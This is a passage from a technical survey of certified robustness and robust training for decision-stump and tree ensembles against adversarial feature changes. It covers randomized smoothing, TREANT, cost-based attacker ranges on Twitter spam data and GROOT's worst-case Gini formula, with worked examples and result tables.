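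### Budgets that features share

The sum over features is exact only because each feature has its own L∞ budget. Under L1 or L2, the features share a single budget. In the three-stump example, crossing the threshold at 0.45 takes a change of just over 0.05, and crossing the one at 0.7 takes 0.2. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker can cross both and bring the score down to −0.4. With an L1 budget of 0.2, the attacker can cross only one, so the worst score is 0.2 and the point is robust.

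Wang and colleagues extended both checking and training to such budgets in 2020. They proved that exact checking of stumps is NP-complete for every finite p above 0 by reducing the knapsack problem to it. Each item of weight w becomes a stump on its own feature, with a threshold w^(1/p) away from the input, and the knapsack's capacity C becomes a budget of C^(1/p).

L0 is the exception, since every changed feature counts the same. The attacker works out how far each feature could lower the score if it could take any value, then changes the features with the largest drops. In the example, feature 1 can lower the score by 1.2 and feature 2 by 0.6, so the point stays correctly classified if one feature changes but not if both do.

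For the other distances, the researchers adapted dynamic programming, a standard method for knapsack problems. Their version divides the budget into small steps and goes through the features one by one. For each amount of budget, it records the lowest score the attacker could reach by changing only the features covered so far. When it adds a feature, it tries every way of dividing the budget between that feature and the earlier ones.

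The method always rounds in the attacker's favour, so its result is never above the true worst score and the certificate is sound. Coarse steps can make the result too low to certify a robust point. In the L1 example, this would happen with steps of 0.1, which would let the attacker cross both thresholds, but steps of 0.05 are fine enough.

For ensembles of 20 stumps on five datasets, this bound was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact L1 error and was 40 to 120 times faster to compute than the MILP. The ensembles were trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's L∞ method, and some were weak against other attackers. An attacker who could set one feature to any value defeated the diabetes model on every test point and the breast-cancer model on 95.6% of test points.

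To train stumps for an Lp distance, Wang and colleagues replaced the exact L∞ margin with the dynamic-programming bound. The loss remains convex in the new stump's two values, so the rest of the search barely changes.

For trees, the method must also track how much of the attacker's budget remains. If an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 pushes a point across a threshold 0.3 away, √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 remains for other features further down that branch. This calculation is simple because each path tests a feature only once. For the earlier trees in the ensemble, the method falls back on the sum of each tree's worst leaf value. Starting training with a small budget and raising it gradually also proved important.

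The new training greatly reduced robust error where L∞ training had failed. On the breast cancer dataset, with an L1 budget of 1.0, it reduced the robust error of stumps from 99.3% to 35.8% and their clean error from 4.4% to 1.5%.

In most other tests, clean error rose. For sandals and sneakers at an L1 budget of 0.5, the robust error of a five-tree ensemble fell from 89.5% to 65.2%, but its clean error rose from 7.9% to 18.7%. Models trained for L1 also lost some L∞ protection. Stumps trained for an L1 budget of 1.0 on the digits 2 and 6 had an L∞ robust error of 15.3% at ε = 0.3, compared with 8.7% after L∞ training.

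### Smoothing without sampling

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, got much better results under L1 and L2 by changing the classifier. They started from randomized smoothing, a technique developed mainly for neural networks. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an input and predicts the label the original model is most likely to give the noisy versions. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of these noisy versions, so it can't change the label probabilities much either.

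Let p be the probability that the original model gives a noisy version the label y. If p is above ½, the smoothed classifier predicts y for every input within a distance R:

- *Uniform noise* between −λ and λ on each feature gives R = 2λ(p − ½) under L1.
- *Gaussian noise* with standard deviation σ gives R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) under L2, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

For most models, nobody can compute p exactly, so users estimate it from samples, typically 100,000 per input. The certificate then holds only with a certain confidence, and the sample size limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which caps R at about 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

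With stumps, p can be calculated exactly, because the noise on each feature is independent, which makes the totals Fₖ independent, and each total has only a few possible values. In the three-stump example, uniform noise with λ = 0.25 spreads each feature evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Feature 1 contributes −0.1 with probability 0.4, 1.1 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 0.4. Feature 2 contributes 0.3 with probability 0.9 and −0.3 with probability 0.1. The score is negative only when −0.1 and −0.3 occur together, which has probability 0.04. So p = 0.96, and the smoothed classifier's prediction is certain to hold up to an L1 distance of 2 × 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.23.

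With hundreds of features, there are far too many combinations to list. Horváth and colleagues therefore round the leaf values to a grid, usually of 100 steps, so that many combinations share the same total. They then build a table of the probability of each total, adding one feature at a time. The deployed model uses these rounded values, so the certificate remains exact for that model.

On the digits 1 and 5, the calculation took less than a thousandth of a second per image. At an L2 distance of 2.0, it certified 65.3% of the test images, while sampling with 100,000 samples per image certified none. Under L1, the two methods gave nearly the same results because the L1 radius depends much less on whether p is 0.9999 or 1.

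### Numerical and categorical features together

Tabular data often includes categorical features, such as occupation, for which a small change has no meaning. Horváth and colleagues let the attacker set up to r₀ categorical features to any value and also change the numerical features within a given L1 or L2 distance. For the categorical features, they compute how much harm changing each one could do instead of adding noise. They then add up the r₀ largest amounts and shift the whole distribution of scores by that total before reading off p.

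Suppose the three-stump example also had a categorical feature whose contribution an attacker could change from 0 to −0.15. Every total would fall by 0.15, so a total of 0.1, which has probability 0.04, would also become negative. This would lower p to 0.92 and the certified distance to 0.21.

The main test used Adult, a census dataset with eight categorical and six numerical features, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers averaged certified accuracy over the two classes. Distances are in standard deviations.

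| Features used | Categorical changes allowed | No numerical change | L2 distance 0.5 | L2 distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | – | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% |
| Both | 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| Both | 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Both | 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% |

Categorical features help a great deal as long as the attacker can't change them. Once the attacker can change two, the Adult model scores barely above 50% on this measure, and it scores below 50% if the attacker can also change the numerical features substantially. A model that always predicts the same class would score 50% at every distance, since no attack can change its prediction. On a dataset of credit risks, the score already falls below 50% with one categorical change and an L2 distance of 0.25. The certificates are valid, but against such attackers they cover too few people to be of much use.

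### Training stumps for noise

A stump trained on clean data can fail badly once noise is added, so Horváth and colleagues include the noise in training. If noise would put a training point left of a threshold with probability 0.7, the point counts as 0.7 of a point on the left and 0.3 on the right. The algorithm picks the threshold with the lowest entropy under these fractional counts and sets each leaf to the share of its count that belongs to class 1. They prove that this choice maximises the expected log-likelihood of the labels under noise. They train one stump per feature, drop those with high entropy and give the rest equal weight.

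On the breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, the resulting ensemble had a certified accuracy of 86.1% at an L2 distance of 0.5. Training on randomly drawn noisy copies gave 75.2%, and training on clean data gave 25.5%.

Such training makes the noisy predictions accurate on average, but a certificate requires nearly all of them to be right. For an L2 distance of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, p has to reach Φ(2), or about 97.7%. Two boosting methods aim at this directly. One adapts gradient boosting and fits each new stump to the gap between the label and the score at the percentile that the certificate depends on. The other adapts AdaBoost, an older method that gives more weight to misclassified points. It trains 20 ensembles in turn, each time giving more weight to the points that the last one failed to certify, and combines them in a weighted vote. (A different robust AdaBoost from the same year counts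 mistakes under attack and uses no noise.)

The table compares boosted smoothing with the two earlier ways of training stumps. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Budget | L∞ training | L1 or L2 training | Boosted smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | L1, 1.0 | 95.6 / 0.7 | 98.5 / 64.2 | 100 / 83.9 |
| Diabetes | L1, 0.05 | 70.8 / 64.9 | 72.7 / 68.2 | 77.9 / 72.1 |
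| Sandals vs. sneakers | L1, 0.5 | 90.8 / 43.0 | 87.6 / 67.8 | 87.2 / 84.2 |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | L1, 1.0 | 96.1 / 55.8 | 92.3 / 66.5 | 96.6 / 94.1 |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | L2, 0.8 | 96.1 / 14.5 | 86.3 / 23.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 |

Smoothing gives the highest certified accuracy in every row, often with better clean accuracy too. Wang and colleagues checked their L1-trained stumps with the exact program, so the difference under L1 comes from greater robustness, not a loose bound. On the image datasets, the smoothed models are also much larger, with 20 ensembles of up to one stump per feature, compared with 40 stumps in the earlier L1 models. Some of the gain there may therefore come from size. The sizes are closer on the tabular datasets, where the smoothed L1 models have at most 40 stumps for breast cancer and 23 for diabetes, compared with 20 in the earlier models.

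The breast-cancer figures also depend on a lucky choice of test cases. Without boosting, the smoothed model had 100% clean accuracy and 81.0% certified accuracy at an L1 distance of 1.0. Averaged over five splits of the data, these fell to 95.2% and 72.8%. The same kind of test on spam emails, with features measured in standard deviations, gave 89.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 73.6% at an L2 distance of 0.5 and 40.9% at 1.0.

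Under L1, training with a lot of noise (λ = 2) put every threshold for the digits 2 and 6 below −1 or above 1.9, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Without noise, all images fall on the same side of such a threshold, but with noise a pixel value of 0 falls below −1 a quarter of the time, a value of 0.5 an eighth of the time, and a value of 1 never. The noise thus turns the stump's sudden step into a gentle slope, so a small change to a pixel can shift the probabilities only slightly. On the digits 1 and 5, models with large λ reached a certified accuracy of 87.3% at an L1 distance of 4.

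These certificates guarantee little against an attacker who can change every feature at once. For an image with 784 pixels, a certified L2 distance of 0.8 covers every L∞ change only up to 0.8/√784 ≈ 0.03, a tenth of the budget that Andriushchenko and Hein used for the same digits.

Exact smoothing also works for single trees and for ensembles in which no two trees share a feature, but not for ordinary boosted trees. Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation in practice, because trees did worse than stumps in the L1 and L2 experiments of Wang and colleagues. But the tree ensembles in those experiments had only five trees each, and those for images were trained on reduced datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein used larger ensembles and found trees more robust than stumps under L∞ on seven of eight datasets.

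## Attackers described by rules and costs, 2019 to 2021

Robust training with a single budget ε assumes that every feature is equally easy to change and that increases are as easy as decreases. Security data rarely fits this assumption. A spammer on Twitter can leave out a hashtag for free and register a domain name for less than the price of renting a server. But the spammer has little control over where the hijacked computers that relay the spam are located. Monotone constraints don't help with a feature that attackers can move both ways, easily in one direction and with difficulty in the other.

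Using a single ε for every feature can also reduce accuracy. If ε is large enough to cover the features that attackers can change easily, training avoids useful splits on features that are harder to change and need less protection. Yizheng Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with four points on a plane. A split trained for one ε classifies three of them correctly under any attack within that ε, but only two against a realistic attacker, who can move points further in some directions than in others. A split trained for the realistic ranges classifies all four correctly, with or without an attack.

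### Leaf values that anticipate the attack

TREANT, the tree-training algorithm of Calzavara and colleagues, replaces ε with a total budget and a set of rewriting rules, each with its own cost. These rules can model some of the attackers usually defined by a distance. One rule per feature that allows any change at a cost of 1 gives an L0 attacker, and rules that allow small steps, each at a cost equal to its size, approximate an L1 attacker. An L∞ attacker would need a separate budget for each feature, which TREANT does not support.

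To score a split, TREANT first finds which training points the attacker can push across the threshold within the budget. This check takes constant time per point when each feature has one rule, but with several rules per feature, the number of rule sequences to try can grow exponentially with the budget.

Some points always go left, some always go right, and the rest form the ambiguity set. If the left leaf predicts u and the right leaf predicts v, the loss under attack is

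Σ_left ℓ(u, y) + Σ_right ℓ(v, y) + Σ_ambiguous max(ℓ(u, y), ℓ(v, y))

Each ambiguous point ends up on whichever side gives it the larger loss, so there is no need to list the attacker's possible arrangements. If ℓ is convex, so is the whole sum, and a standard solver can find the best u and v.

After choosing a split, TREANT sends each ambiguous point to the side where its loss is larger and continues growing the tree. Calzavara and colleagues call this robust splitting. The algorithm also records how much the attacker has spent on each point. If pushing a point to its current node took 80 units of a budget of 100, only 20 remain for changes further down.

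### Attacks that change as the tree grows

Robust splitting decides which way an ambiguous point goes before the rest of the tree is built, but a real attacker sees the finished tree and may send the point the other way. Calzavara and colleagues show this with squared error as the loss and seven points whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can change feature p of each point by up to 1 but cannot change feature q. The tree first tests whether p is at most 1. The points with targets −2 and −1 always go left and those with target 2 always go right, but the attacker can send the point with target 0 either way.

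1. *Ordinary training* leaves the ambiguous point on the left and predicts the average on each side, −1 and 2. The loss is 2 without an attack. Pushing the point to the right raises its error from 1 to 4 and the total to 5.
2. *Robust splitting* picks −1.5 and 1.6 instead. The attacker still pushes the point to the right, because 1.6² = 2.56 is more than 1.5² = 2.25, but the total is now only 3.7.
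3. *A second split*, on q, divides the right side. The ambiguous point shares a leaf with one of the points with target 2, and the leaf predicts 1. The other three points get a leaf that predicts 2. If the attacker kept pushing the ambiguous point to the right, the total would fall to 2.5. But its loss there is now only 1, so the attacker leaves it on the left, where its loss is 2.25. The total is 3.75, which is worse than before the second split.

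TREANT prevents this with constraints. When it sends an ambiguous point to one side, it takes the smaller of the point's two possible losses as a limit. Later splits must keep the point's loss at or above the limit on that side and at or below it on the other. In the example the limit is 2.25, so the leaf that the ambiguous point reaches on the right must predict at least 1.5. The second split then gets the values 1.5 and 2, the attacker gains nothing by switching sides, and the total falls to 3.

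The error is kept large on purpose because reducing it further would worsen the prediction for the other point in the leaf without hindering the attacker, who can get a loss of 2.25 on the left anyway.

Calzavara and colleagues call this property attack invariance. It ensures that the attack TREANT assumed at earlier splits remains one of the attacker's best options, so each new split reduces the true worst-case loss on the training data. It does not certify predictions on new inputs. The implementation tracks how much of the budget the attacker has used on a point but not how far the point has moved, so a tree can test each attackable feature only once on any path.

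In a random forest, TREANT trains every tree against an attacker with the full budget. This overstates the threat, because a real attacker has to fool many trees with one set of changes. Calzavara and colleagues note that overestimating the attacker cannot harm security but might reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

### TREANT on four datasets

Calzavara and colleagues tested TREANT on census records, wine quality, credit-card defaults and malware, with separate attack rules for each dataset. In the census data, a person can hide a divorce (cost 1), understate their education by one level (cost 20), raise their capital gains by up to $2,000 (cost 50), and raise their weekly working hours by up to 4 (cost 100). In the malware data, the attacker can add any of three imported functions at a cost of 20 each.

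To measure robustness, the researchers split the range of each attackable feature at the ensemble's thresholds and tried one altered input for every combination of intervals within the attacker's budget. The search is exhaustive, so the scores under attack are exact for these rules. The table shows the AUC under attack, in percent, at the smallest and then the largest budget, with the same budget in training and testing.

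| Dataset | Largest budget | Adversarial boosting | Four-case scores | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 120 | 90 → 79 | 88 → 53 | 90 → 89 |
| Wine | 100 | 82 → 76 | 80 → 71 | 82 → 80 |
| Credit | 60 | 75 → 62 | 75 → 72 | 77 → 74 |
| Malware | 60 | 95 → 94 | 97 → 97 | 97 → 97 |

TREANT's score drops by at most three points as the attacker gets stronger, while the four-case method's score falls almost to chance on the census data. The four-case method does as well as TREANT on the malware data, where the attacker can only switch on three binary features. Calzavara and colleagues report only a slight loss for TREANT when there is no attack.

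TREANT's lead over adversarial boosting may come partly from the type of ensemble. Its trees formed a random forest, and ordinary forests were harder to evade than ordinary boosted trees in the same tests.

TREANT's forests also largely stopped using the features under attack. On the credit data, they gave those features almost no weight. On the wine data, they still relied on alcohol level but hardly used residual sugar or volatile acidity, which adversarial boosting and the four-case scores both used. An ordinary forest trained without the attackable features might therefore have done nearly as well on some datasets, but the experiments did not include such a forest.

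In the researchers' own implementations, TREANT took about three times as long to train as the four-case method on wine and about the same time on credit. The solver accounted for only 20% to 30% of the time. But in tests by Gerlach and colleagues, TREANT mostly failed to finish training, tuning and checking the models within 48 hours on the three larger datasets, even with each limited to 10,000 samples. Vos and Verwer, whose own method trains in seconds, attributed TREANT's slowness to its exhaustive search for attacks and its solver.

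### A smooth maximum for LightGBM

TREANT changes how a tree chooses its splits. *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019), from the same year, keeps LightGBM's tree-growing algorithm and changes only the loss function.

The robust loss on a point is the maximum over all the versions of it that the attacker can produce, which causes two difficulties for boosting. There can be infinitely many versions, and a maximum has no derivative where two versions tie. The first difficulty disappears because their trees split only at feature values that occur in the training data. Altered inputs that fall between the same neighbouring values always reach the same leaf, so one representative of each group is enough. For the second, the researchers replace the maximum with a smooth approximation called LogSumExp:

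log Σ_z exp(ℓ(h(z), y)), summed over the representatives z

For three versions with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, this gives about 2.33, slightly above the true maximum of 2.0. Its derivative weights the versions by 12%, 16% and 72%, so the most harmful one has the most influence on the next tree.

The test used census records of about 48,000 people and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The attacker earns less but wants to appear to earn more to get a loan. Precision is the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, recall is the share of real high earners the model finds, and F1 combines the two. The arrows lead from no attack to the strongest attack. Recall does not change, because only low earners attack.

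| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 76.3% → 62.5% | 63.5% | 69.3% → 63.0% |
| Adversarial boosting | 84.2% → 82.2% | 50.5% | 63.1% → 62.6% |
| LogSumExp loss | 76.4% → 65.3% | 66.3% | 71.0% → 65.8% |

Calzavara and colleagues conclude that the new loss, LogSumExp, gives the best trade-off because it has the highest F1 both with and without an attack. They attribute the low recall of adversarial boosting to the points it adds to the training set, which are all altered low earners and push the model towards predicting low incomes. LogSumExp avoids this because the weights of a point's versions add up to 1, so someone who could lie in many ways counts no more than someone who could not lie at all.

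A lender might still prefer adversarial boosting. The precision and recall figures imply that for every 1,000 real high earners, the attack raises the number of wrongly accepted low earners from 197 to 381 with the ordinary model, from 205 to 352 with the LogSumExp loss, and from 95 to 109 with adversarial boosting. The LogSumExp loss stops few of the false claims, and its better F1 comes largely from finding more of the real high earners. The experiment covers a single dataset. The method also has to generate every representative attack before training, which the researchers hoped to avoid in later work.

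### From costs to ranges

Yizheng Chen and colleagues wanted to use knowledge of attackers' costs without searching through sequences of rules. In their method, an analyst states directly how far each feature can fall and how far it can rise.

1. *Rank the changes by cost.* Analysts consider how much money a change takes, whether it breaks the attack and whether it attracts attention. An account that sends more tweets than 99% of users, for example, is easy to spot. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change and on whether the attacker starts from a malicious or a harmless example.
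2. *Sort them into four categories:* negligible, low, medium and high cost. Increases and decreases of the same feature can fall into different categories.
3. *Give each category a range,* as a share of the feature's largest value. Cheaper changes get wider ranges.

Suppose an attacker can change a feature by up to 0.12 if the change has negligible cost and by up to 0.06 if it has low cost. Raising the number of IP addresses in a chain of web redirections has negligible cost, while lowering it has low cost. For a split on this feature at 0.50, the ambiguity set therefore extends farther below the split than above it, from 0.38 to 0.56.

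The algorithm then estimates the worst case by placing the ambiguous points one at a time. This method works with XGBoost's score and with the Gini impurity in random forests. The ranges can also vary by point, so an analyst could, for instance, rule out any change to harmless examples.

The researchers consider their ranges as expressive as TREANT's rules, but fixed ranges have no total budget, so the attacker can use the full range of every feature at once. Fixed ranges can cover everything a rule-based attacker might do only by including combinations that would exceed that attacker's budget.

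### Benchmarks with equal ranges

Yizheng Chen and colleagues first tested their split scoring on its own, with the same range for every feature. Averaged over four datasets, evading their boosted trees required changes 2.78 times as large as evading ordinary ones. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, the false positive rate and the exact mean minimum L∞ distortion for random forests.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Earlier robust scores | One point at a time |
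|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 99.3% / 1.0% / 0.238 | 99.3% / 1.0% / 0.349 | 98.5% / 2.0% / 0.387 |
| cod-rna | 96.5% / 3.0% / 0.033 | 92.6% / 3.7% / 0.051 | 89.4% / 5.7% / 0.068 |
| ijcnn1 | 97.9% / 1.5% / 0.028 | 93.9% / 0.8% / 0.054 | 92.3% / 0.1% / 0.111 |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | 99.4% / 0.7% / 0.041 | 99.3% / 0.7% / 0.190 | 99.4% / 0.5% / 0.266 |

On average, the new forests need changes 3.52 times as large as the ordinary ones and about 1.5 times as large as those trained with the earlier robust scores. (The paper's text says 1.7, but the four ratios in its table average 1.5.)

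The largest gain over the earlier scores, on ijcnn1, is misleading. About 90% of the test points belong to one class, and the new forest rarely predicts the other, which explains its tiny false positive rate and its AUC of only 75%. A model that nearly always predicts the same class is hard to evade but not very useful. The researchers acknowledge the problem and cite it as a reason to use ranges based on costs. The new scoring improves robustness without losing accuracy only on the digits.

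### The Twitter spam study

Yizheng Chen and colleagues ran their main test of attacker costs on 423,000 Twitter links, 44% of them malicious, which they also used in their later work on global properties. They described each link by 25 features of the account that posted it and the servers it passed through. They rated three changes as high-cost. One was shortening the geographical distance covered by the redirections, and the other two would require renting more "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate illegal content.

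Boosted trees were trained with 19 sets of ranges, and each model was attacked with a version of the exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that minimises cost, a weighted sum of the changes, instead of distance. The weights are inversely proportional to the ranges used in training, so the attacker knows which changes the defender considered low-cost.

The table compares four of the 19 models with an ordinary model and three models trained with the four-case scores and a single ε. It lists the four models' ranges for negligible, low, medium and high costs. In the first cost column, the attacker cannot make the three high-cost changes. In the second, those changes have the same weight as medium-cost ones.

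| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Attack cost, high-cost changes impossible | Attack cost, high-cost changes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| ε = 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| M1: 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| M2: 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
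| M5: 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| M6: 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The paper's headline result is that M2 raises the attacker's cost 10.6-fold. M6 seems the better choice because it raises the same cost 10.4-fold with higher accuracy and fewer false positives. M6 also beats the model with ε = 0.03 on every measure in the table and is slightly harder to evade under L1 and L2.

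The models with larger ε are even harder to evade, but they flag too many harmless links for most spam filters. At ε = 0.1, the model raises the attacker's cost 15.6-fold but flags one in eight harmless links as spam. Cost-based ranges therefore offer a better trade-off between robustness and false positives, but not the highest robustness. Some of this advantage may come from the better split scoring, since the study includes no model that combines the new scoring with a single ε.

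The comparison with the ordinary model has a similar weakness, because that model had 30 trees of depth up to 8, while the robust ones had 150 trees of depth up to 24. The absolute costs are also low. Features run from 0 to 1 and negligible-cost changes have a weight of 1, so 0.106 is the cost of changing one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range.

### When the rules or costs are wrong

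All these methods protect only against the attacker that the analyst describes. Calzavara and colleagues chose the rules in the TREANT experiments after examining which features mattered in the data, not from observed attacks, and call them "evocative of plausible attack scenarios". TREANT still works well when the analyst gets the attacker's budget wrong. Forests trained for a much weaker attacker were nearly as robust against the strongest one as forests trained for it. But the researchers did not test attacks that use changes no rule covers.

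The Twitter results give an idea of how much a wrong assumption about the attacker can weaken a model. Training for M1 and M2 assumed that attackers cannot make the three high-cost changes. The first cost column makes the same assumption, so it could not show the effect of getting it wrong. When those changes are allowed, the cost of evading M1 falls from 0.099 to 0.051. The weight of medium-cost changes also drops from 4 to 3 between the two columns, but this can account for a fall of at most a quarter. The rest comes from the changes that M1's training ruled out. M6's training allowed for small changes of this kind, and the cost of evading it falls only from 0.104 to 0.090.

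Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that defenders need only a lower bound on an attacker's costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. This is true of a model that is robust at the lower bound, but training for lower costs does not always produce one. M5 has ranges four times as wide as M1's, yet it costs only a third as much to evade and makes more mistakes. Perhaps the attacker in training can move so many points that nearly every split looks equally bad, which leaves the algorithm little basis for choosing between them.

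TREANT gives the attacker the same budget for every input, although a fraudster has more reason to spend money disguising a $2,000 transaction than a $200 one. Kireev and colleagues instead set the budget for each input to the attacker's gain minus a minimum profit. They found that training with equal budgets can reduce robustness against attackers who pursue the most valuable targets. Their defence relies on gradients, so it cannot be applied directly to trees.

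Separate rules or ranges for each feature also do not capture the dependencies between features. A spammer who removes a server from a chain of redirections makes one change, but it may alter the length of the chain, the number of IP addresses and the distance covered. Calzavara and colleagues left such dependencies to future work.

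## Faster greedy training of robust trees, 2020 to 2022

As of 2019, methods for training trees that account for an attacker at every split were either slow or approximate. TREANT runs a solver at each split, and the four-case shortcut of Chen and colleagues can miss the worst attack. In 2020, Vos and Verwer showed that this trade-off is largely unnecessary with the Gini impurity, because a short formula gives its worst-case value under attack. Their algorithm, GROOT (Growing Robust Trees), uses the formula to score each split in constant time.

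### A formula for the worst-case impurity

Suppose l₀ ordinary messages and l₁ spam messages are certain to end up left of a threshold, and r₀ and r₁ are certain to end up on the right. The attacker can put another i₀ ordinary and i₁ spam messages on either side, and places m₀ and m₁ of them on the left. The left side then holds a = l₀ + m₀ ordinary and b = l₁ + m₁ spam messages, and the right side holds c = r₀ + i₀ − m₀ and d = r₁ + i₁ − m₁. For two classes, the weighted Gini impurity over all n messages simplifies to

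S = (2/n)·[ab/(a + b) + cd/(c + d)]

The attacker wants to make S as large as possible. Vos and Verwer prove that S is concave in m₀ and m₁, so it reaches its maximum wherever both derivatives are zero. Setting the derivative with respect to m₁ to zero gives a²/(a + b)² = c²/(c + d)², which means that ordinary messages make up the same share of both sides. The derivative with respect to m₀ leads to the same condition. Solving it for m₀, with N₀ and N₁ as the class totals at the node, gives a line of solutions:

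m₀ = [l₁(r₀ + i₀) − l₀(r₁ + i₁)]/N₁ + (N₀/N₁)·m₁

Chen and colleagues had found the same condition but searched for the best match by going through the movable points, whereas GROOT calculates it directly. All points on the line are equally harmful, so GROOT takes the one closest to the arrangement without an attack, which moves the fewest messages. It then rounds m₀ and m₁ to whole numbers and clips them to the allowed ranges, 0 to i₀ and 0 to i₁.

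In Split 1 of the earlier example with 10 spam and 10 ordinary messages, l₀ = 1, l₁ = 6, r₀ = 6, r₁ = 1 and i₀ = i₁ = 3, so the line is m₀ = 5 + m₁. Without an attack, m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 3, and the closest point on the line is m₀ = 4, m₁ = −1. Clipping changes this to m₀ = 3, m₁ = 0, so all six movable messages cross and the impurity is 0.48, the true worst case. The formula also gives 0.48 for Split 3, whose weakness did not show up in the four cases. GROOT therefore picks Split 2, which has a lower impurity of 0.42.

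Clipping can leave the result slightly short of the worst case. Suppose 5 spam and 3 ordinary messages are fixed on the left, 5 spam and 4 ordinary are fixed on the right, and 3 more ordinary messages on the right can move. Moving two of them gives each side as many spam as ordinary messages, with an impurity of 0.5. The closest point on the line is m₀ = 1, m₁ = −1. Clipping m₁ to 0 leaves a single move and an impurity of 0.495.

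### From one split to a forest

An ordinary tree needs a candidate threshold only where a point changes sides. GROOT also needs one where a point enters or leaves the ambiguity set. A point at 0.4 that can move by 0.1 therefore yields candidates at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and n points yield at most 3n per feature. GROOT sorts the candidates and sweeps through them, updating the counts as each point changes status. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time per feature grows with n log n, as in ordinary training.

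Users can set a separate limit for each feature without adding training time, because the limits only shift where a point enters and leaves the ambiguity set. For categorical features, GROOT tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups, so each additional category doubles the work.

If only spammers attack, m₀ and i₀ are zero and the formula becomes

m₁ = [l₀(r₁ + i₁) − l₁r₀]/(l₀ + r₀)

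This can change which split GROOT chooses. In Split 1, the three movable spam messages still cross to the right, but the ordinary messages do not move, so the impurity rises only to 0.36. GROOT would then choose Split 1 over Split 2.

After choosing a split, GROOT sends the points to the two children in the worst-case proportions. If only some of the movable points of a class have to cross, it picks them at random. Vos and Verwer considered moving the points closest to the threshold but expected this to distort the data further down the tree, since those points may also resemble each other in other features. Because the selection is random, two runs on the same data can produce different trees.

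The 2020 version of the paper also has a parameter ρ, the share of attackable inputs that attackers alter. GROOT treats the rest as fixed on their original side. With ρ = 1/3, only one spam and one ordinary message can cross in Split 1, so its impurity is 0.32 and it beats Split 2. A malware detector might use a low ρ if few malware authors disguise their files. Vos and Verwer ran all their GROOT experiments with ρ = 1, so they did not measure how much clean accuracy a lower value would recover.

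GROOT forests use the standard random-forest recipe, with no limit on the depth of the trees. The method handles only two classes.

### GROOT compared with slower methods

In the 2020 experiments, Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 small public datasets and let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. Averaging their results over the datasets gives an adversarial accuracy of 76.9% for GROOT, 76.6% for TREANT, 74.9% for the four-case heuristic and 55.9% for ordinary trees. GROOT did better than TREANT on spam emails (87.4% against 83.7%) and worse on sonar readings (43.2% against 50.0%).

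Vos reprints the 2021 version, which rescales the features, sets ε for each dataset between 0.05 and 0.3, and adds ensembles. Its averages exclude the spam email dataset because TREANT had not finished training on it after several days. On the other 13 datasets, GROOT trees averaged about one percentage point more adversarial accuracy than TREANT, seven more than the four-case heuristic and 33 more than ordinary trees. GROOT forests were about 2.5 points ahead of Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting with the loss bound. The more robust models tended to lose up to five points of clean accuracy.

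A one-point lead over TREANT on such small datasets means little. Vos and Verwer also had to modify TREANT to imitate an L∞ attacker, which is outside its usual setting. Not every dataset was useful for comparing the methods, either. Vos and Verwer (2022) later calculated in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* that at ε = 0.1, the budget used here, no model can beat always predicting the larger class on the blood-transfusion data.

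The gain in speed is much clearer. The 2020 version reports that GROOT trained about two orders of magnitude faster than TREANT on average, and the 2021 version reports three to six orders. Gerlach and colleagues later found that TREANT forests took about four orders of magnitude longer to train than the faster robust methods. GROOT is no faster than the four-case heuristic, which Vos and Verwer ran inside the same code, but it computes a more accurate score in the same time.

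On images, GROOT forests came close to the loss bound on digits but not on shoes. Both tests used ε = 0.4.

| Model | Digits 2 vs. 6: clean / adversarial | Training | Sandals vs. sneakers: clean / adversarial | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 99.7% / 0.0% | 3.9 s | 95.8% / 0.0% | 5.9 s |
| Four-case forest | 98.9% / 89.1% | 2.1 min | 90.0% / 52.6% | 4.3 min |
| GROOT forest | 99.4% / 91.9% | 2.5 min | 89.0% / 70.4% | 5.0 min |
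| Loss bound | 99.2% / 92.7% | 5.1 h | 88.9% / 75.9% | 13.5 h |

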